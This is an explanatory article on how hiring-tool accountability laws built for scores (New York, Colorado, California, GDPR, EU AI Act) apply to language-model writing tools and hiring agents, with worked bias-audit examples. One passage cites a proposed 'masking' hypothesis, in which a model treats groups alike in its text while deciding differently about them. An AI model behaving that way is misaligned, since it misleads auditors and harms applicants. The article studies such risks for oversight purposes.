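# Accountability rules built for scores, and AI systems that write judgments and take actions

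## How score-based decisions are overseen, and what changes with text and actions

Employers, lenders, insurers and public agencies use automated systems to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a benefit. Many of these systems take data about a person and return a score, meaning a single number or label, such as a credit score or the word "recommended". Much of the law and supervisory practice for these systems is based on the assumption that they return a score. A rule is score-centred when its scope, test or remedy relies on that assumption.

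Newer systems often produce something other than a score. Large language models write assessments of people in ordinary prose, and agents built on those models take actions, such as sending an email or closing a file. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) traces this whole change in recruitment software, from programs that matched one CV with one job, through ranked lists of candidates, to workflows that gather evidence, compare people and carry out some of the steps themselves. Whether the older oversight still works on such systems depends on what input each part of it needs, which is easiest to see in the scoring case.

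### From a person's data to a decision

Suppose an insurer is hiring claims handlers and buys a tool that scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Everyone starts with 12 points. Each year of relevant experience adds 6, up to ten years. A professional certificate adds 18 and a second language 10, while a gap in employment of more than a year subtracts 12. The insurer interviews everyone who scores 65 or more. One applicant has seven years' experience, the certificate, no second language and an eighteen-month gap. Her score is 12 + 42 + 18 − 12 = 60, so the insurer rejects her.

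Commercial products usually learn their weights from data and may use far more inputs, but they follow the same sequence of data, score, threshold and decision. For example, the hiring company Eightfold scores candidates between zero and five on how well they fit a job, as Kulp reported in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (2026).

Oversight applies to this sequence at several points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) notes that New York City has required bias audits of automated employment decision tools since July 2023, and that the EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Under both laws, someone must decide whether the law's definition covers the product before anyone measures anything.

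An auditor can compare the shares of men and women who reached the threshold of 65. The auditor can do this without the formula, using only each applicant's group and result.

The reasons a refused person receives come from the step between data and score. Since the formula is a sum, the insurer can tell the applicant that she missed the interview because of the gap, without which she would have scored 72. It can also tell her that a second language would change the result by raising her score to 70. US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons. In hiring, the plaintiffs in the lawsuit that Kulp describes are trying to extend the rules on consumer reports to Eightfold's scores, so that applicants could see the information about them and correct it. Eightfold says the allegations are without merit. Pauline Kim, a professor of employment law, told Kulp that the 55-year-old statute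 behind the suit would bring only limited transparency even if the courts applied it.

Validation compares the score with what happens afterwards. If people who scored 90 handle claims no better than people who scored 66, the score does not measure what the insurer bought it to measure. This is hard to check because the insurer sees only the work of the people it hired. Zhao and Wei also point out that a single "match score" can cover several judgments, such as whether a person meets the requirements and whether either side is likely to respond. A tool that learned from recruiters' clicks may predict job performance badly even if it predicts clicks well.

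Human review takes place between the score and the decision. A recruiter can open the file of an applicant who scored 60 points, read the CV and overrule the tool. Each step is recorded, and for a scoring tool these records are easy to keep because the inputs, the formula version, the score and the decision fit on one row of a spreadsheet. Anyone with that row and the formula can recompute the score.

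The group comparison serves US discrimination law, which is older than the software and has separate statutes for employment, credit and housing. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) describes two doctrines central to many of these statutes. One is disparate treatment, which is intentional or direct discrimination, where someone decides on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race or gender. For an algorithm, this doctrine often amounts to a ban on using the characteristic as an input.

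A facially neutral practice has a disparate impact when it causes an unjustified difference in outcomes between protected groups, even if no one intended it. The 12-point deduction is not based on sex, but it would affect women more if more women than men had taken time out to raise children. The insurer could defend the deduction by showing that it serves a business purpose, but would have to drop it if a less discriminatory alternative served that purpose equally well.

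### Language models, agents and runs

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far (the prompt, plus whatever the model has already written), it computes a value *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts these values into probabilities:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

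The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The temperature, *T*, controls how spread out the probabilities are.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently each time, gives a toy example of a customer-service system with four possible next steps. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for denying the request. Software that always takes the most likely option looks up the order every time, but software that draws at random according to these probabilities, as most chat products do, does something else more than a third of the time. The probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at a temperature of 2.

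An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can call tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a database. A surrounding program gives the model a goal, the history so far and a list of the tools. The model may answer with a tool call, a short structured instruction that names a tool and its inputs. The program executes the call and adds the result to the history, and the model writes again. A run is one complete sequence of these steps on one case. Its trace is the stored record of the inputs, the tool calls, what the tools returned, any approvals and the results.

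The loop makes random variation more consequential than in a chat, where a different token may change only the wording. Hydari and Iqbal show that two runs of an agent can be identical until a single token differs, after which one looks up the order and the other escalates the case. Each run then works from different information, and the difference can grow with every step.

A model can give different answers to the same request even with the random draw turned off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the software set always to pick the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The main cause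 is the varying load on the server. It processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This causes tiny differences in rounding, which can change the result when two tokens are almost equally likely. With modified software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generation was slower.

An operator can therefore remove this source of variation, but others lie outside the model. An agent reads live databases, web pages and clocks, so it may get different data when a run is repeated later, unless someone has saved the tools' original outputs and replays them.

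### One hiring tool in three versions

Three different products can handle the insurer's vacancy. One is the scoring tool described above. A language model can also give the recruiter a score. One of the 22 US recruiters whom Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) asks ChatGPT for a percentage match between a CV and a job description.

The writing tool gives the hiring manager a paragraph about each applicant and no number. The paragraph is a written judgment, meaning free text in which a model assesses a person. For the applicant with the gap, it might read, "Solid experience and fully certified, though an unexplained break raises some questions about commitment." The manager reads forty of these paragraphs and picks eight people to interview. If this applicant is not picked, the gap may be the reason, or the manager may have liked eight others better, and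 there is no figure like the 12 points to show which.

Recruiters already work in a similar way. One recruiter in the study uses an AI tool to summarise candidates' interview answers and passes the summary to the hiring manager. The recruiter said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to go back to the full transcripts. Surati and colleagues describe generative AI as an "invisible architect" of hiring. The recruiters regard the decision as theirs, but they base it on job requirements, interview questions and summaries that the software drafts.

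The hiring agent searches for candidates, requests more information from some, schedules interviews with some and closes the files of others. It might email the applicant about her gap, wait three days, receive no answer and close her file. A second applicant with the same gap might get an interview slot immediately because the model sent no such email in that run. Zhao and Wei use "recruiting agent" only for a system that keeps track of a case, observes through tools and adapts its next step to what it finds. They call it action-capable only if it can also change an outside system or start consequential communication under explicit authority. The insurer's agent meets both definitions.

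LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant has several of these parts. In Computer Weekly's *LinkedIn touts agentic AI to slash recruitment time*, the company's engineering vice-president Prashanthi Padmabhan describes a supervising agent that interprets a recruiter's request and assigns work to sub-agents, which search for candidates, query the employer's applicant database or write outreach messages. Padmabhan says that the recruiter makes the final decision. LinkedIn also says that the product cuts the number of profiles recruiters review by 62%, so the recruiter chooses from candidates the agent has already filtered. A recruiter in the interview study, whose agent screens CVs, moves the 15% it approves to the next stage "almost blindly", and the agent's decision is presumably final for the other 85%.

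The agent also covers more of the hiring process than the scoring tool. Surati and colleagues divide recruitment into job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offer. The scoring tool works within screening, while the agent also sources candidates and arranges interviews. A person can drop out of the agent's process before anyone would say selection had begun.

### How an oversight tool can fail

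When regulators or auditors apply a score-centred rule to the writing tool or the agent, it may fail in any of three ways.

If a statute covers only products that issue a score, the insurer can avoid the audit requirement by replacing the score with a written paragraph, even if the manager relies on the paragraph just as heavily.

A rule may also apply but require a quantity that nobody can compute. Zollo and colleagues trace this problem to the output. A conventional classifier's output often maps directly onto a decision, such as who gets a job or a loan, but generated text often does not. If a system describes one applicant as "solid" and another as "promising", somebody must decide how to convert those words into results before calculating a pass rate, and two auditors may convert them differently.

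The remaining failure is harder to notice because the auditor gets a number that looks fine. Suppose the agent interviews half of the men and half of the women whose files are complete, but it asked women for extra documents twice as often, and applicants who gave up at that point were not counted. The two interview rates are equal, but they leave out the harm done by the extra requests. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) use the word "masking" for a related possibility, that a model treats groups alike in its text and still makes different decisions about them. They propose this as a prediction to test. Zhao and Wei conclude more generally that as software takes over more of the process, evaluation must cover the list, the case, the sequence of steps and the eventual outcome, as well as the single match between a person and a job.

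These failures affect some oversight methods more than others, because some never needed a score. Comparing groups requires a result for each person, such as a scheduled interview or a closed file. Zollo and colleagues note that if a language model screens CVs and directly decides who gets an interview, disparate impact law applies to it as it would to an older classifier. Giving reasons is more demanding, because the reasons should name what actually produced the decision. The writing tool supplies fluent reasons with every paragraph, but they may not be the real ones. Validation requires a prediction definite enough to turn out wrong, and "raises some questions about commitment" is too vague for that. A human reviewer can work without a score but needs something to check the tool's account against, such as the transcripts, which few people open.

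Scoring tools and agents both need records, but what the records must contain depends on the output. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish accountability, the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, from auditability, the property of a system that makes this possible. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. One spreadsheet row is enough for the scoring tool, but a row reading "file closed, no reply" for the agent would be accurate and still omit that the second applicant never got the question.

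## Which systems the laws cover

The insurer has to compare its hiring tool with the definitions in several laws to find out whether it owes applicants a bias audit, a notice or a human review. Most of these definitions depend on both what the tool produces, such as a score, and how much the person making the decision relies on it. Coverage under the EU's AI Act depends mainly on the purpose for which a company supplies the tool. The scoring tool, the writing tool and the hiring agent can therefore each fall under one law but not another, even when they reject the same applicant.

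### New York City and "simplified output"

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools. AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*, an unofficial copy of the ordinance in a database of AI legislation, defines these as tools that come from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". A tool is covered only if the employer uses its output to "substantially assist or replace" someone's discretion when screening people for a job or a promotion. The employer then needs an independent bias audit less than a year old, a public summary of the results and a notice to candidates.

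The city's rules of April 2023 narrowed this definition. Paretti, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *New York City Adopts Final Regulations on Use of AI in Hiring*, a guide from the employment law firm Littler, explain that the employer must rely on the output in one of three ways:

- as the only criterion for the decision;
- as a criterion that carries more weight than any other;
- to overrule a conclusion that someone reached from other factors, including a human decision.

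A tool whose score counts equally with an interview is probably outside the law. The technology must also generate a prediction or a classification, and a computer must at least partly choose the inputs and their weights to improve accuracy. The insurer's simple points system is probably exempt if staff decided to deduct 12 points for a gap, however strictly the insurer applies the threshold of 65. If software learned the same deduction from past hires, the law covers the system.

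Whether a paragraph of prose counts as "simplified output" is debatable. On a narrow reading, output is simplified when the tool has reduced a person to a number or a category. The phrase "raises some questions about commitment" does not put the applicant in a category or predict anything definite. An employer could also argue that the model's developer set its weights to predict text, and that nobody tuned them to improve predictions about claims handlers.

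On a broad reading, the word "including" leaves the list open, and a recommendation does not have to be a number. "I would interview her" is a recommendation whether it stands alone or ends a paragraph. The city's rules also exclude tools that only translate or transcribe existing text, which would have little purpose if the law could never cover prose. Paretti and colleagues give an assessment of a candidate's fit as an example of a prediction, and the writing tool mostly produces such assessments. The broad reading seems better for a paragraph that assesses or advises, and the narrow one for a paragraph that only repeats the CV.

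The reliance test still applies on the broad reading. A manager who picks eight people from forty paragraphs without opening a CV relies on the paragraphs alone. If she reads the CVs too, someone must establish whether the paragraphs carried more weight than anything else she considered. She can hardly measure how much one sentence affected her, whereas an employer can write the weight of a score into a formula.

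The rules cover only people who have applied for a specific job, so they exclude the hiring agent's search for candidates. They also define screening as determining whether someone should be selected or advanced. The agent's email about the gap determines neither, although an unanswered email leads to a closed file. Closing an applicant's file fits this definition better. Closing some files while keeping others open classifies the applicants, and the ordinance covers tools that replace human discretion. An employer could still argue that the agent issued no output for anyone to rely on, but both points weigh against that argument.

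### Why a missing audit in New York is hard to interpret

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), report finding 18 audit reports and 13 notices through the search and a follow-up survey. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the employers in the sample had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

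Some of the 95% of employers with no visible audit are complying with the law and others are not, but researchers cannot tell them apart from outside. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it is keeping private or that it posted where nobody can find it. A missing notice may have gone to applicants by email. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance because they do not know how many employers the law covers.

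The reliance test is a large part of the problem, because two employers can lease the same model and have different duties if one describes the score as decisive and the other calls it one factor among several. The researchers emailed employers to check their findings, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the sample had published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool. Another company had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in New York.

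Employers also have a financial reason to read the definition narrowly. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case could cost far more, so a published audit with poor results may be riskier than no audit. The city depends on complaints to find violations, but applicants seldom know which software assessed them.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) described a longer search with similar results, which found 44 reports covering 116 audits up to early November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% use applicant tracking software. Not all tracking software meets the city's definition, so this gap does not measure violations either. Tools that write prose add to the uncertainty, because an employer can privately decide that prose is not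 "simplified output" and leave no sign that it considered the question.

### Colorado's "other information" and its exemptions

Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's page on the act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. For covered systems, it requires notice, an explanation of adverse outcomes, and the opportunity to correct data and obtain human review. It does not require a bias audit.

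The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) begins with a broad definition of automated decision-making technology. It covers technology that processes personal data and computes a score, a recommendation or "other information" that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The writing tool easily fits this definition. The points system does too, even if the insurer's staff set every weight by hand, because the act requires computation but not machine learning. The act excludes a list of ordinary technologies, including databases, spell-checkers, calculators and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning, but a dedicated scoring program is not on that list.

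The act covers a technology that meets this definition only if it materially influences a "consequential decision", a term that includes an "action" about a person's access to or selection for a job. Including actions makes the term fit the agent, which may act without announcing a decision. The act also protects people who have not applied, if an employer evaluates their access to an opportunity in Colorado. Insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms are exempt for their insurance business but not for their hiring.

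Several exemptions apply to text. One covers tools that an individual uses only for tasks such as summarising, translating, drafting or routing information, if the purpose is "human review of administrative processing". A strict reader could take that phrase to include paperwork but not the assessment of candidates. Another exemption covers summaries prepared for human review more generally, but only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome.

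Suppose the writing tool describes the applicant with the gap in four different ways:

1. "Seven years in claims, certified, eighteen-month gap."
2. "Solid experience and fully certified, though an unexplained break raises some questions about commitment."
3. "Certified and experienced. Interview."
4. "Eighteen-month gap. No second language."

The first version is exempt because it only summarizes the CV. The version about commitment draws a conclusion about her that is not in the CV, so it loses the exemption if that conclusion affects the result. The version that ends with "Interview" is a recommendation.

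The summary that mentions only the gap and the missing language is the difficult case. Both statements are true and neither is an opinion, but the model left out the applicant's experience and certificate, and the manager will probably draw the inference herself. One could argue that choosing those two facts was itself a judgment about the applicant. An employer could answer that every summary leaves something out, so by this argument no summary would be exempt. The act does not settle the question, and an auditor who read only the summaries would not notice the omission.

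A general chat tool is exempt only if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy prohibits that use. The recruiter in the interview study who asks ChatGPT for a percentage match arguably intends the tool for such a decision, so a ban in the chatbot's terms would not be enough to exempt this use. The company behind the chatbot has disclosure duties only if someone marketed or configured it for such decisions, so the employer could be the only party with duties under the act.

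The important exemption for the agent covers "routine scheduling", administrative routing and workflow management. It does not apply when the activity materially influences who is selected. Booking an interview looks like scheduling, but the insurer's agent offers slots to some applicants and sends questions to others. The act also excludes "search", listed with advertising and content moderation, and a vendor might argue that this covers the agent's search for candidates.

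### The draft rules on material influence

Under the act, an output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and affects the outcome. The attorney general can clarify this test by rule. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, defined "other inference" as "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" that the technology reaches. Under that definition, even "solid experience" is an inference, and the remark about commitment certainly is. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the draft published with the notice, include an example of a company that builds an application on other firms' language models, so the department evidently expects the act to cover such products.

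Under the notice's proposal, an output such as a score or inference would also be presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it concerns the person, the outcome is consistent with it, and either the decision-maker reviewed it or the employer used it to filter what the decision-maker saw. This works well for scores, since a score of 60 is clearly consistent with a rejection. But the paragraph about "solid experience" and "questions about commitment" is consistent with both an interview and a rejection, so either the presumption applies whatever the manager does, or someone must first label the paragraph as positive or negative.

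The department offered two versions of the test. Under Standard 1, a factor is negligible only if its effect was trifling or incidental. An employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the decision-maker recorded a judgment before seeing the output. Under Standard 2, a factor is negligible if it was not substantial, as can happen when independent information played a much larger role. The employer would then rebut the presumption by showing that a person with the necessary authority and expertise reviewed substantial other information, and that the outcome was consistent with it.

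If the insurer's manager reads each paragraph and then the CV, the insurer has a good chance of falling outside the act under Standard 2. This routine would help less under Standard 1, because she sees the paragraph before forming her own view. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, also concluded that companies could more easily claim under Standard 2 that a technology is out of scope.

The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce but asked the department to delete the "consistent with the outcome" part of the presumption. He argued that the rule treats correlation as causation, because a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption. The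 Chamber also wanted at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the start of the duties.

The objection about causation is correct that agreement between a tool and a reviewer does not prove that one influenced the other. But the presumption is only a starting point, and the employer holds most of the evidence about how its reviewer worked. Without some presumption, Colorado could end up like New York, where each employer decides for itself how much its tool mattered and outsiders cannot check.

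The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the draft rules a positive step in comments with two consumer and children's organisations. But EPIC counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing on 26 October that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups at the same hearing complained of conflicts with existing laws and of the short timetable. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. According to Crenshaw, the department has said it will at first focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

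### California's test of human involvement

California's regulations on automated decision-making also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers, broadly those with annual revenue above about $28 million or with large data operations. For these businesses, coverage depends mainly on how they use a system's output, rather than on its form. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Hiring is one of the covered areas.

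Human involvement, as defined, requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The insurer's manager has that authority, but if she reads only the forty paragraphs, she analyses no other relevant information, and on the wording of the test the writing tool would be covered. It would not be covered if she also opened the CVs and studied them.

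California's rules cover the agent when it closes a file without anyone reviewing the case. They probably don't cover its request for documents, because they concern decisions to provide or deny a job or service, and a request does neither directly. Colorado's threshold is much lower, as the technology trade association CCIA (2026) complained in its comments on the state's rules. An output can be more than a trivial factor in a person's judgment even if it falls well short of replacing that judgment.

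### The SCHUFA judgment and written reports

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such decisions only where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, and it must provide safeguards. For years, companies that calculated scores could say that Article 22 did not apply to them, because their customers made the decisions.

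A German bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21.

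The court held that SCHUFA's calculation was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the resulting probability value when deciding whether to grant credit. It read the word "decision" broadly and treated the calculation as profiling. The German court had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges also said SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection. The bank could not explain a score whose workings it did not know, and the agency, which did know them, would not have to explain the score because, on that reading, it had made no decision.

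Suppose a recruitment agency's language model writes a report on each applicant, and the insurer rejects nearly everyone whose report is unfavourable. Much of the court's reasoning would apply. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour, and the result does not have to be a number. The gap in protection would also be the same, since the insurer could not explain how the agency's model produced the report.

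The ruling may not reach so far. The court considered a probability value about a person's ability to pay, not free text. It is also harder to prove that a reader drew strongly on a report than on a score, because a researcher can compare low scores with refusals directly but must first classify reports as favourable or unfavourable. The court's reasoning probably applies to a report that works as a verdict, with readers following it almost every time, but this is much less certain for a report that mixes praise with doubts and leaves the reader to weigh them.

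If the insurer runs the writing tool itself, no outside agency is involved, and the usual question under Article 22 is whether the manager has a real part in the decision. Guidance from EU data protection authorities requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the result, so a manager who approves whatever the text suggests does not exempt the tool from Article 22. An agent that closes files on its own is more clearly covered, since the GDPR's preamble gives e-recruiting without human intervention as an example of an automated decision.

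### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The AI Act avoids much of this difficulty because its high-risk list is organised by purpose. Annex III covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Act's definition of an AI system includes "content" among the possible outputs, so written paragraphs count as well as scores. The insurer's points system is covered if software learned the weights, but the Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

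The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence the outcome. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format, or if it only prepares for an assessment by a person, which a vendor of summaries would naturally claim its product does. The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, as the GDPR defines profiling, so a tool that comments on an applicant's commitment could not use it.

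The list depends on a system's intended purpose, so the supplier of a general chatbot has not necessarily supplied a high-risk system when a recruiter uses it to screen CVs. But an employer that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can take on the legal duties of a provider, which are heavier than those of a user.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The EU has postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery, to 2 August 2028. Papers written before the change give the 2026 date for Annex III systems.

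### How far the existing wording reaches

The law therefore leaves little gap for written judgments. A paragraph that tells a manager whom to interview is a recommendation in the ordinary sense, and Colorado's phrase "other information" would be hard to broaden. Business groups also read Colorado's act this way. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) warned in its July comments that the act could cover "a very broad range of ordinary business activity". The EU's AI Act applies to candidate evaluation in any form.

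This view is largely right for the output tests. Outside New York, the insurer gains little by replacing its score with a paragraph stating the same opinion. It gains more by having a manager read something else before deciding, because California's test and Colorado's Standard 2 both depend on what the manager did. A manager's reliance on prose is harder to measure than reliance on a score, but the loophole exists for both. The wording also covers the agent's smaller steps less well, such as a request for documents, which can end an application without counting as a decision.

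The table shows how each law applies to the three tools. The entries are based on four assumptions: software learned the scoring weights, the insurer is large enough for California's rules to apply, the manager reads the paragraphs but not the CVs, and the agent closes files without approval. The Colorado entries use the definition of inference in the August draft.

| Law | Scoring tool with a fixed threshold | Writing tool | Hiring agent |
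|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Covered | Disputed; covered if the paragraph is "simplified output" | Probably covered when it closes an applicant's file; searches for candidates are outside |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Covered | Covered if an opinion or recommendation materially influences the result; a purely factual summary is exempt | Covered for any action that materially influences selection, possibly including steps before an application |
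| California regulations | Covered | Probably covered; outside if the manager also analyses the CVs | Covered when it closes a file; probably not when it requests documents |
| GDPR Article 22 | Covered | Uncertain; the case is stronger if the manager nearly always follows the text | Covered when it closes a file |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk | High-risk if the text evaluates the person | High-risk, including the search for candidates |

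## Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

A tool covered by Local Law 144 needs a bias audit. The main statistic in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose 300 people apply to the insurer, 200 from group A and 100 from group B, and the scoring tool passes everyone who scores 65 or higher. If 60 applicants from group A pass, the group's selection rate is 30%. If 21 from group B pass, its rate is 21%, and its impact ratio is 21/30 = 0.70.

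That is below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other agencies adopted in 1978. The EEOC is the main federal enforcer of workplace discrimination law. Under the guidelines, federal agencies will generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick and colleagues note that the EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

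The ratio doesn't account for how many people applied. Three more passes in group B would have raised its rate to 24% and the ratio to 0.80. If both groups were equally likely to pass, a gap of nine points or more would still appear by chance in about one in ten pools of this size. With 3,000 applicants, a gap that large would very rarely appear by chance. The guidelines therefore allow agencies to discount a low ratio that comes from small numbers.

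### The median version for scores

Some tools return a score without passing or failing anyone. For these, New York's rules require the auditor to find the median score of all applicants and count how many people in each group scored above it. If 120 of the 200 people in group A scored above the median (60%) and 30 of the 100 in group B did (30%), group B's impact ratio is 30% divided by 60%, or 0.50.

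The same tool and applicants can therefore produce a ratio of 0.70 at the insurer's threshold and 0.50 at the median. Only the top 27% get an interview, so the gap around the median affects nobody's result. The median can also hide a gap at the threshold. If half of each group scored above the median, the ratio there would be 1, even if 75 of the 81 people who reached 65 were from group A and 6 were from group B. The ratio at the threshold would then be 0.16. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the city's audits for relying on metrics that do not represent how employers use the tools.

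### Missing groups and pooled data

Both calculations need a full list of applicants, with each person's result and group. An employer with a scoring tool usually has the list and the results, but many applicants leave the questions about race and sex blank. Suppose 60 of 200 applicants in group A pass (30%) and 27 of 100 in group B pass (27%), which gives a ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants, who did not state a group, all fail. If all 50 belonged to group B, its real pass rate would be 27 out of 150, or 18%, and the ratio would be 0.60.

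Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often put tools below the four-fifths threshold (0.8). But they report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios published in the 13 different audits from the earlier *Null Compliance* study were above it. A fifth of the ratios had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups.

The city also lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose another customer of the insurer's vendor passes 40 of 200 people in group A and 59 of 200 in group B. The combined pass rates are 25% and 26.7%, so the pooled audit shows almost no difference, even though the insurer's own ratio is still 0.70.

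Better audits would require more personal data. Goodman argues in *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* (2025) that outcomes can be audited only if applicants disclose private information and agree to let employers keep it.

The categories an audit must cover are now in some doubt. According to AGORA's copy of the ordinance, they are the race and sex categories that employers must report to the EEOC each year. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish those reports, and on 8 December it voted 2–1 to do so, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). An employer could argue that the audit will then have no categories to cover. The city could answer that the ordinance only used the reports to specify a list of categories, which seems the more sensible reading.

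### From a low ratio to an unlawful practice

A low ratio does not by itself make a practice unlawful. The disparate impact doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, regardless of the company's intent. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

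The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out how a claim proceeds:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

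An impact ratio helps only with the applicant's opening claim, and only if it measures the practice she is challenging.

### Counting decisions when the tool writes prose

The insurer's manager reads forty paragraphs from the writing tool and picks eight applicants. Suppose she picks six of the 24 applicants from group A and two of the 16 from group B. The selection rates are 25% and 12.5%, so the impact ratio is 0.50. An auditor can calculate this without reading the paragraphs. But one vacancy proves very little, because picking one fewer person from group A and one more from group B would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

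Even over hundreds of vacancies, this figure measures the combined effect of the tool and the manager. A gap could arise because the tool writes less favourable paragraphs about group B, because the manager responds differently to equally favourable ones, or because the CVs differ. With the scoring tool, the insurer can see where the gap arose by calculating one ratio for the people who scored at least 65 and another for those the manager then interviewed. It can't do this with the writing tool, which produces no intermediate result to count.

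The median test needs scores, so someone would have to grade the paragraphs first, and the ratio would then depend partly on the graders. Paragraphs that end with "Interview" or "Do not interview" are easier to audit, because the auditor can count each "Interview" as a selection. A vendor could make this calculation possible by having the model always add a verdict, but the manager might still respond more to the remark about commitment than to the verdict.

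### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

For the scoring tool, looking for an alternative mostly means rescoring the same 300 people. Title VII forbids separate thresholds by race or sex, so each version has to treat everyone alike. The insurer might get these results:

| Version | Group A passes (of 200) | Group B passes (of 100) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 65 | 60 (30%) | 21 (21%) | 0.70 |
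| Threshold of 70 | 40 (20%) | 17 (17%) | 0.85 |
| Threshold of 65, no deduction for a gap | 62 (31%) | 27 (27%) | 0.87 |

With these applicants, lowering the threshold would eventually worsen the ratio, which is only 0.50 when the threshold is at the median score. Raising the threshold improves the ratio but leaves fewer people to interview. Dropping the 12-point deduction improves it slightly more and brings in eight more candidates. The insurer could also ask the vendor for a different model. In each case, it can check whether the new scores predict good claims handling as well as the old ones did.

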